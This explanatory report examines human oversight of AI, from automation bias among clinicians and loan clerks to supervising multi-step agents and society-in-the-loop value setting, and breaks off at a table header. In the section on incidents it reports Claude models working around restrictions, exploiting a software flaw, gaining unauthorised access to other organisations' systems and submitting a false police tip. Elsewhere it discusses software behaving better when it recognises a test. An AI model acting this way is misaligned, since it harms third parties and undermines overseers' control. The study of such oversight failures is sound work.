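The usual proposals for improving review are to explain the system's results, train the reviewers or slow them down. The evidence for explanations is disappointing. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate this effect.

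Sources had a mixed effect on the dermatology physicians. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These groups are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the AI, so we can't be sure the sources changed their minds. Still, an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong.

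People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

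A brief exercise before the decision may help more. In the American hiring experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link concepts such as race and status. Taking the test made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings were averages from three other language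 models, so the doctors had help from other machines in deciding where to look. Such guidance may be a good use of a reviewer's time, but it works only as long as the models don't all make the same mistake.

The case for a forced delay is less direct. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. More time might reduce the size of mistakes more than their number, although allowing people more time is different from making them wait.

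A bank could also require its clerks to form their own view before they see the score. The dermatology physicians did this, but they still gave up their answer 17 of the 48 times that they were right and the AI was wrong.

Walter (2023), in ZEW's policy brief on the AI Act, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

### Whether to remove the person

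Lawmakers could stop requiring human review where it makes a good system worse. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, proposes a right to demand AI and a duty to use it where it outperforms people. She also proposes that the law prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

Lobel argues that lawmakers hold AI to a double standard because they look at its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare AI and people on six points: present performance, how many people each can serve, how well we can understand their decisions, how easily we can detect their failures, how much they can improve, and who is liable. She also wants lawmakers to treat safety and job losses as separate issues. In 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Lobel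 thinks he was right, because a driver's intervention could make the truck less safe, and society should deal with lost jobs through retraining and social policy.

The comparison she asks for is the right place to start, and it favors her argument wherever the software is much more accurate than its reviewers. Some of her examples are less convincing. She cites an official estimate that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes, but that figure doesn't include the crashes software would cause if it replaced human drivers. Her aviation example supports automating routine control, but not removing the pilots. She points out that airliners may fly only 1,000 feet above one another if they have accurate instruments and use the autopilot. But they still carry pilots, and those on Air France Flight 447 had to take over when ice blocked the sensors.

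Rare failures are a serious problem for her proposal because a good average can hide them. Suppose the bank's software is wrong in 1% of 400 files on a normal day, but in 50% on a day when it receives corrupted data. If the clerk from the earlier example reviews every file, she adds about 13 errors on each normal day and removes 112 on the bad one. Her review is worthwhile only if more than about one day in nine is bad. A supervisor who noticed the corrupted data at once and stopped all lending could prevent all 200 errors without adding any on normal days. Rare failures are therefore a much better reason to keep someone who can stop the system than to have a clerk check every file.

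Another reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to want a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues argue that people may also be there to protect the dignity of those affected. An essay in Noema defends a right to freedom from automation, partly because automated systems can erode people's ability to make their own decisions. Green adds that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context.

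Lobel considers it irrational that patients in experiments would accept worse health care to have a human decide. It may be irrational for some of them, especially if they overestimate doctors. But a patient who understands the difference in quality and still wants a doctor to listen to her is acting on a preference rather than a false belief. Her choice is a reason to offer a human decision-maker to people who want one, but it does not justify imposing a less accurate human on a patient who would prefer the machine.

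The right to contest a decision is the strongest reply, because people are more likely to appeal when they know that something is wrong, so a larger share of the decisions under review are mistakes. If 40 of the 2,000 applicants whom the bank's software refuses in a week appeal, perhaps 16 of those 40 refusals are mistakes. To correct more mistakes than she creates, the clerk now only has to be more than one and a half times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. With the same abilities as before, she corrects about ten mistakes and creates about one. She would also have time to hear facts that were never in the file. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending decisions, likewise finds human judgement most important in ambiguous cases.

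A bank could therefore accept much of Lobel's argument and still employ clerks for appeals, which the GDPR may require anyway. The clerks wouldn't help applicants who don't suspect a mistake. In the example, 1,960 people never appeal. If only 3% of their refusals are wrong, that is about 59 mistakes, almost four times as many as among the appeals.

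## Supervising AI agents that act over many steps

A clerk who handles appeals reviews one refusal at a time and can uphold or reverse it. AI agents seldom leave a reviewer with a single decision like this, because they use software tools over many steps, and each step depends partly on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with an agent that takes 40 steps to process each application. It asks applicants for missing payslips, emails employers to confirm salaries, updates records, works out what each applicant can afford, writes the answer and pays out the loan.

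Hardly any of these steps looks like a decision about a loan. But if the agent misreads a payslip at step 6, the calculation at step 20 and the letter at step 38 will be wrong too. Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the share of applications with at least one wrong step is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%.$$

The clerk can repair some of the damage, for instance by correcting a record, but she can't take back an email sent to the wrong employer about someone's loan.

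Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing agents before release isn't enough, because developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions and so can't list everything they might do. Checking the final result isn't enough either, since an agent asked to write a letter may write it perfectly but delete a file along the way.

Baum and colleagues imagine a "Secretary Agent" that answers a research leader's mail, arranges her meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every item would give her back the work she wanted to delegate, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may never notice that one reply contained a student's unpublished results.

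### Five ways to supervise an agent

The bank could have its clerk supervise the agent in at least five ways. The times below assume that she needs 15 seconds to look at one step and that four of the 40 steps are risky.

| Arrangement | What the clerk sees | Attention per application | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Each step by itself, before it runs | 10 minutes | She loses track of where the steps lead |
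| Approve risky actions | Only steps marked as risky, such as a payment | 1 minute | Someone has to mark the right steps |
| Approve a plan | The intended steps, before any of them runs | Perhaps 2 minutes | The agent may depart from the plan or meet something unexpected |
| Monitor and interrupt | A running display of what the agent is doing | As long as the agent works | The agent may act faster than she can read |
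| Review afterwards | The result and a log | 2 to 10 minutes, when it suits her | Some steps are already beyond repair |

Approving all forty actions one by one takes the clerk ten minutes, as long as a full review of the file, but the clerk only glances at each action.

Companies usually combine these arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent platform lets a person approve or reject an action, or take back control to change its details. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who have worked out similar combinations themselves. They restrict an agent beforehand, plan the task with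 it, watch it work and correct the result.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin. This makes every arrangement in the table safer, because a mistake in a draft does no harm until someone sends it.

### How people approve actions

The best published data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

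According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission requests. That alone doesn't prove much, since most commands are probably safe. But many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Changkun, a software blogger, reports that some users inserted their own code into Anthropic's desktop app to get past its confirmations.

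Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

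The company's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People refused only six of the 116 it let through, so a human approver would have added almost nothing as a second check in this test.

Anthropic was comparing people with its own product to justify a new default, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. The published results also omit how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test, so readers can tell that the check caught far more of the danger, but not whether it was better overall. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap between 14% and 89%.

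In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode a check can block the agent's actions, and if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Asking reviewers for approval less often should reduce fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too many requests can make an agent less safe. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so a bank that relied on approvals would need to do more than reduce the number of requests.

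### Plans get more attention than steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. A user who rejects a plan has probably read it, though she may be rejecting it because she wants something else, not because it is dangerous.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how involved the person stayed. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

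Plans therefore look more useful for preventing trouble than for dealing with it. Chen and colleagues found that people's interventions depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed. At the bank, a clerk might approve a plan to "confirm the salary with the employer" and then see no need to intervene when the agent writes to a different company with a similar name. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

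*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better when a person could review and steer them than they did alone. Agents have improved quickly since those studies, so the benefit of human involvement may now be smaller on routine tasks.

### Watching and checking afterwards

Watching an agent continuously takes the most attention, and few people keep it up. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much to read. One said that following it too closely turns a person into "more of a maintainer of AI". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer called Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to approving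 items one by one only when the work affects other teams.

People who check an agent's work afterwards can choose when to do it, but they have to know what to look for. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a fault that made an automatic check fail, or code with a silent fault that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it.

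Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described lapses in their checking. One watched YouTube while the agent worked. Another checked carefully at first, then stopped once the agent seemed to be doing well. A third resumed checking only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Reviewers like these depend on failures being obvious, but an agent's most harmful mistake may leave a result that looks fine.

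### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse the longer people use agents. A user has to do her own work while approving the agent's steps, checking their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences. The agent produces more text than she can read, so she takes shortcuts. As the agent does more of the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes less able to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this the "irony of automation", in which people have to take over in the hardest cases, the ones automation has left them least prepared to handle.

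Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which people then approve even faster. This can happen unintentionally whenever developers count approval as a sign that the action was right.

In Anthropic's experiment, people became less careful within a session, but a night's sleep might restore their attention. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for a lasting loss of skill on research into older forms of automation, users' own accounts and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that her coding skills were "getting rusty". This evidence makes the decline plausible but doesn't show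 how quickly or how far people overseeing agents would lose their skills, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a user to judge, whereas an agent acts on the user's authority. They also argue that better logs and explanations will not be enough, because no interface can relieve a reviewer's exhaustion after hours of approvals. They are right about the exhaustion, but it is also a reason to ask reviewers for fewer approvals.

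Their remedies include showing related changes together after each complete piece of work, instead of interrupting the user at every step. At important moments, the software could ask the user which assumption her approval depends on. Employers could have people regularly do the work without AI, compare the agent's summaries with the raw logs, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing. They warn that employers could misuse data on how carefully people review, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

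Slowing users down can work alongside Anthropic's approach, though the two seem opposed. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for anything that needs no human judgement, and clear limits on what an agent may do without approval. A bank could let software block obviously dangerous commands and save the awkward questions for the few steps where a clerk has information the software lacks.

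### Finding out 81 days later

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes actions the company's Claude models took during testing and internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal in the cases it had found.

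Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic had discovered the tip only after more than two months, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

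The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The harm was small because of how the tip line handled the message, not because anyone at Anthropic stepped in. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, even a perfect review in October would not have recovered the lost time or spared the victim's family. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change.

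Companies can also miss incidents because there is so much to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, so the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, which would take a person working full time more than 70 years at one minute per transcript.

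Late review still let Anthropic notify the affected organisations and look for a pattern. Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task, and is changing its training in response. It also moved some safeguards earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic, describes an automated check that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

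### Which definitions still fit

The expert group's definition of a person in the loop requires that the person can intervene in every decision cycle. The cycle is obvious for a loan score, but for the bank's agent it could be one step, one email exchange or the whole application. The clerk's workload depends heavily on which the bank chooses. Crootof and colleagues' 2023 definition, a person involved in one particular decision, also leaves unclear what counts as one decision, as their example of the lift suggests.

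A clerk who can watch an agent's actions on a running display and pause it is still "on the loop" if the agent works slowly enough for her to follow. But stopping an agent safely is harder than stopping a system that only produces a score. The AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be stopped in a safe state, and an agent paused after it has paid out a loan but before it has recorded the debt is not in one.

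"In command" fits best because it covers decisions about whether and how to use the agent. Two design ideas also suit such agents because neither depends on finding a single moment of decision. Methnani and colleagues' variable autonomy, from 2021, lets people change a system's permissions while it runs, and the 2022 team's moral operating domain specifies in advance what a system ought not to do.

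### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that for agents, reacting to individual actions or overall patterns is no longer enough, and that people should also exercise *anticipatory oversight*, before the agent starts. The person who delegates the work writes a *normative agenda* of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person. The agent plans and acts within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, then revises the agenda.

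For the Secretary Agent, an agenda might include these rules:

- The agent may arrange meetings and answer routine questions without asking.
- It may not send unpublished results to anyone outside the research group.
- Requests from students take priority over requests from journalists.
- It must pass on complaints, and any message that fits no category.

Suppose the research leader discovers at the end of the week that the agent treated a student's request for a reference as a minor matter and declined it. She adds a rule about references.

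Of Sheridan's five steps of supervision, the research leader does more planning, instructing and learning, and less monitoring. Managers delegate to human staff in much the same way, but human staff pick up unwritten norms from colleagues, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues point out that neither is reliably possible with an agent, so the research leader has to make her broader commitments explicit. They see this as a way to meet the tracking condition of meaningful human control over a long task.

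One weakness of this approach is that people can only write rules for what they foresee. The handover conditions help if they are broad enough to cover unfamiliar cases, but if they are too broad, the research leader is back to approving dozens of items an hour.

Baum and colleagues identify four places where an agenda can fail: in specifying it, translating it for the agent, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting what happened. Anthropic's "persistence" cases look like failures of compliance, since restrictions existed and Claude worked around them. A written instruction to the model is therefore too weak when an action could do serious harm. The limit has to be in something the model cannot change, such as an account without permission to make payments. According to Anthropic, the drawback of isolating an agent this way is that someone has to configure each new capability it needs.

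Baum and colleagues think that the person who sets the agent's agenda must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for a company that can test the agent and restrict its access, but harsh for an individual user who wrote a sensible rule and had no way to make the agent obey it. She could become another moral crumple zone unless the developer answers for the agent's failures to comply.

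The bank is in a better position than that user because it could deny the agent access to payments and let it draft emails to employers but not send them. The clerk would then handle two of the 40 steps, both hard to undo. She could spend five minutes on each in the time it would take to glance at all 40.

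## Society in the loop: who settles the values a system follows

The clerk who approves the loan agent's two riskiest steps can stop a payment to the wrong account, but only the bank's managers decide how many reliable applicants the bank may refuse to avoid one bad loan, and whether it may consider postcodes. Those decisions affect far more people than the payments she stops. Rahwan, then a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, argued that when a system affects a whole society, society should settle the values the system follows. He called this *society-in-the-loop* in an August 2016 blog essay and developed the idea in an article published online in 2017 and in print in 2018.

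### What an operator cannot settle

According to Rahwan, a human in the loop corrects a system that misbehaves and is accountable for the harm it causes. Crootof and colleagues later included both roles in their list. Rahwan says the programmers of a self-driving car could be among those held accountable, in a slower loop that takes years.

Both roles are easiest when everyone agrees on what the system should achieve. Passengers all want an autopilot to land the plane safely, so a pilot can tell when it is failing. People don't agree on what software should achieve when it controls millions of cars, selects the news for millions of voters or allocates work across an economy. A person monitoring a news filter may not know when to correct it, because readers disagree about what a balanced selection is.

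Rahwan argues that for systems with such broad effects, society has to agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. He treats credit scoring as a job for a human in the loop, which is right for correcting errors such as a wrongly entered age. But a score like SCHUFA's also has broad effects, because it can lead one bank after another to refuse the same person, and no clerk can settle how cautious the score should be.

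Rahwan sums up his proposal in a formula:

$$\text{SITL} = \text{HITL} + \text{Social Contract}.$$

Society-in-the-loop control combines human-in-the-loop control, in which people monitor and correct the system, with a social contract. The contract adds an agreed standard for what to correct and a public that judges whether the system keeps to it.

The idea of a social contract comes from political philosophy. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people accept a powerful ruler because strangers can cooperate safely only if someone enforces their agreements. Later philosophers, including Locke and Rousseau, argued that the ruler must carry out the will of the people and answer for violating their rights. Rahwan compares some algorithms to such rulers because they have power over important parts of people's lives, even if no government runs them.

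Society's loop is much slower than the clerk's. She responds to one application, whereas society responds to the effects of many thousands, through elections, laws, the press and campaigning organisations. Rahwan likens this loop to public feedback on regulations. He also notes that citizens in a democracy leave the details to others but can replace the people in charge. The public has no obvious equivalent power under his algorithmic contract, since pedestrians, for example, can't vote out a carmaker's engineers.

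### Passengers against pedestrians

Rahwan sees three gaps between this idea and practice: people struggle to state their values in a form engineers can use, to negotiate trade-offs, and to verify that a system complies. All three arise in his example of a self-driving car that divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians.

Lawyers and ethicists are good at noticing how a self-driving car might wrong pedestrians, but an engineer can't program an instruction like "be fair to pedestrians". Rahwan suggests design methods that consider people's values from the start, surveys in which large numbers of people judge concrete cases, and automated analysis of how people react on social media. The social media analysis covers only people who post, so it is the weakest of the three as a guide to what a society wants.

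Once people have stated their values, they have to negotiate. Passengers buy or hire a self-driving car, while pedestrians bear some of its risk without taking part in the purchase. Economists call such a risk a *negative externality*. Rahwan compares the problem to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents but also driving, so regulators look for a balance that the public accepts and adjust it as they learn. Car software is harder to regulate because it involves many more design choices and, if it learns, may shift the balance after release.

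Suppose a carmaker can choose among three settings for emergencies that endanger one passenger and one pedestrian. The percentages are invented.

| Setting | Passenger's risk of death | Pedestrian's risk of death | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the passenger | 5% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Balance the risks | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Favour the pedestrian | 30% | 2% | 30% | 16% |

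One of the two kinds of tool Rahwan offers for making such a choice is *computational social choice*, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, for example by voting. The result would depend on who votes, since people who think of themselves as passengers would choose the first setting and people who think of themselves as pedestrians would choose the third.

The other tool comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Derek Leben applied this to self-driving cars in 2017. He argued that people who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian would choose the *maximin* option, the one whose worst outcome is least bad. That is the balanced setting, where nobody's risk exceeds 18%.

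But someone behind the veil might assume she is equally likely to be either person and want the best chance of survival. She would then choose the first setting, because its average risk is 15% instead of 18%. Somebody has to choose between the tools before they can produce an answer, and that choice is as contestable as the choice of settings. Rahwan lists both tools without saying which should prevail.

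If society nevertheless agrees on the balanced setting, reading the source code would do little to verify that the carmaker uses it, because a learning system's behaviour also depends on its data. Rahwan recommends judging algorithms by what they do, as we judge people. The researcher Latanya Sweeney, for example, found that searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Professional auditors could likewise send invented applications to hiring software or run a car's software through simulated traffic.

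The software might recognise the simulation and behave better than usual, as some cars' "defeat devices" did in emissions tests. A simulated city full of moral dilemmas would be easy to recognise. Rahwan therefore wants continuous monitoring under real conditions, partly by other programs that raise an alarm when they detect bias.

This can take a long time when the relevant events are rare. If the carmaker secretly used the first setting, an auditor would need records of about 250 real emergencies to have an 80% chance of showing that pedestrians faced a 25% risk instead of 18%. By then, about 18 more pedestrians and about 33 fewer passengers would have died than under the agreed setting. The carmaker would probably argue that it had saved lives overall, and the public would be negotiating the setting again.

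Rahwan expects the contract to need revision because technology changes what people find acceptable. For example, people now tolerate less privacy because smartphones are so useful. This also means a company can win approval for a practice by first making its product indispensable, so present opinion isn't always good evidence of public agreement.

### From society to a paid crowd

In *Modular oversight methodology*, Kyriakou and Otterbacher (2024) note that Rahwan's idea has remained theoretical and is hard to put into practice. They had begun to develop a practical version in 2023, with a literature review of what human oversight requires.

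For the review, they ran 15 searches on Google Scholar in October 2021 and took the top 100 results from each. They screened these 1,500 results by title, abstract and keywords and kept 550. From the 550 they chose five articles to read closely, two from philosophy and three that combined several disciplines. They wanted articles that were influential, relevant in their own judgement, theoretical in outlook and in line with EU guidelines. They then sorted the requirements they found into five foundations of oversight:

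- *Transparency*: audits, measures of bias, and processes that people can inspect and understand.
- *Explainability*: explanations that people can interpret, and techniques for predicting what a system will do.
- *Accountability*: a clear division of responsibility, and an audience able to question those responsible.
- *Trust*: benefits that the public finds meaningful, and risks that somebody can prevent or reduce.
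- *Law and ethics*: respect for rights, rules on data, competent regulators, and accessible ways to obtain redress.

Five hand-picked articles can support a list of topics for designers to consider, but they can't show how widely scholars share these requirements or that oversight works better when all five foundations are in place. The selection is also narrower than it looks, because the philosopher Luciano Floridi co-wrote three of the five. The researchers looked for articles that reflected EU guidelines, so any agreement between their list and those guidelines is partly a result of how they chose the articles.

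The researchers cite the articles' "citation growth" of 169% to 422% as validation. The lowest figure refers to a rise from 1,041 to 1,759 citations, which is growth of 69%. Citations also measure influence rather than whether a requirement is sound. To their credit, the researchers call the review a conceptual snapshot and ask for a larger, systematic one.

The review also sketched a method for involving three groups: experts from several disciplines, people affected by the system, and members of the public whom it doesn't affect. The method is "modular" because users can adapt it to a country's laws and to each kind of system. For the COMPAS risk scores used in American courts, experts would inspect audit results, and citizens would help look for socially harmful behaviour. The division is sensible because defendants may notice harms that experts overlook, and people unaffected by the scores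 may find it easier to be impartial.

In their 2024 paper, Kyriakou and Otterbacher call true society-in-the-loop "a noble but impractical goal", because nobody can involve an entire society. They propose *diversity-in-the-loop* instead, in which developers hire crowd workers, people paid to do short online tasks, and select them for a mix of characteristics. Some are easy to observe, such as age, and others are not, such as values or personality. In one study they cite, people who had attended a bail hearing judged the fairness of a bail algorithm differently from people who had not, which suggests that experience matters.

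The method has five phases. A bank that wanted to test its scoring software might go through them like this:

1. *Preparation.* The developers and other stakeholders, whom the method calls overseers, agree on the values and laws that the software must respect. They also set the budget, the task and the mix of workers.
2. *Recruitment.* They hire 300 workers with different incomes and from different districts.
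3. *Inspection.* Each worker judges 20 loan decisions about invented applicants, which gives 6,000 judgements, while the overseers follow the results.
4. *Review.* The overseers analyse the judgements. If they find them insufficient or unrepresentative, they return to recruitment.
5. *Decision.* The overseers decide whether the software has a problem and what to do about it.

This could be a valuable way to test a product. In one of Kyriakou and Otterbacher's examples, a developer learns that an image-recognition service describes darker-skinned people in stereotyped terms, and can drop the service before building it into other software. But it is a weak social contract, because the overseers write it before hiring any workers and make the final decision after the workers have left. People affected by the software no longer have a separate role in the process.

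Returning to recruitment after review also creates a risk. A bank might reasonably hire more workers if too few came from one district, but it could also keep hiring until it liked the answer. It should therefore decide in advance on the sample and the reasons for enlarging it. Kyriakou and Otterbacher acknowledge that crowdsourcing platforms have too few workers from some groups and that companies may be unwilling to disclose how their systems work. They have not yet investigated whether the method is effective or works on a large scale.

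### What happened when researchers asked the public

Rahwan and his colleagues had already started the best-known survey of public values for AI. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who would die. In one case, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Each session had 13 such cases, which varied nine factors.

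Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, so the survey is little help with the carmaker's three settings. Respondents also chose between deaths that were certain to happen, while carmakers mostly must divide risks. Someone who would rather save a pedestrian than a passenger hasn't said whether she would accept an 18% risk to each.

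Only about a fifth of the participants (492,921) gave information about themselves. In this group, age, gender, income, education, politics and religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. But Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries whose preferences differed substantially. The sample of 2.3 million was not representative, because all the participants had chosen to visit the website. The survey was part of a research project, so it did not oblige any carmaker to change its software.

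Later exercises were more closely connected to systems in use. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's policy brief on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles that the model uses to choose between possible answers. The experiment was meant to test what would happen if the public supplied those principles.

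In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a sample of 1,002 adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements on an online platform called Polis. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates and anything offensive, unclear or irrelevant. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across two opinion groups, stopping at 95 separate ideas, and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

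Roughly half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public version did about as well as the other in language and mathematics, and it relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a standard test. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

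This shows that public input can go through the whole training process without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also compared only one model of each kind, so some of the difference in bias could be due to chance.

Anthropic added only one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, according to the company's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). The principle tells the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were unchanged from May 2023. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped the company with its new constitution of January 2026, ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports. Experts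 can greatly improve such a document, but consulting them is different from asking the public.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on matters covered by the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Instead of writing rules, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

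OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so the 80% doesn't measure agreement with the document alone. Researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, as did another AI model in a separate procedure. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the document.

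| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Who decided what to use | Effect on a system in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
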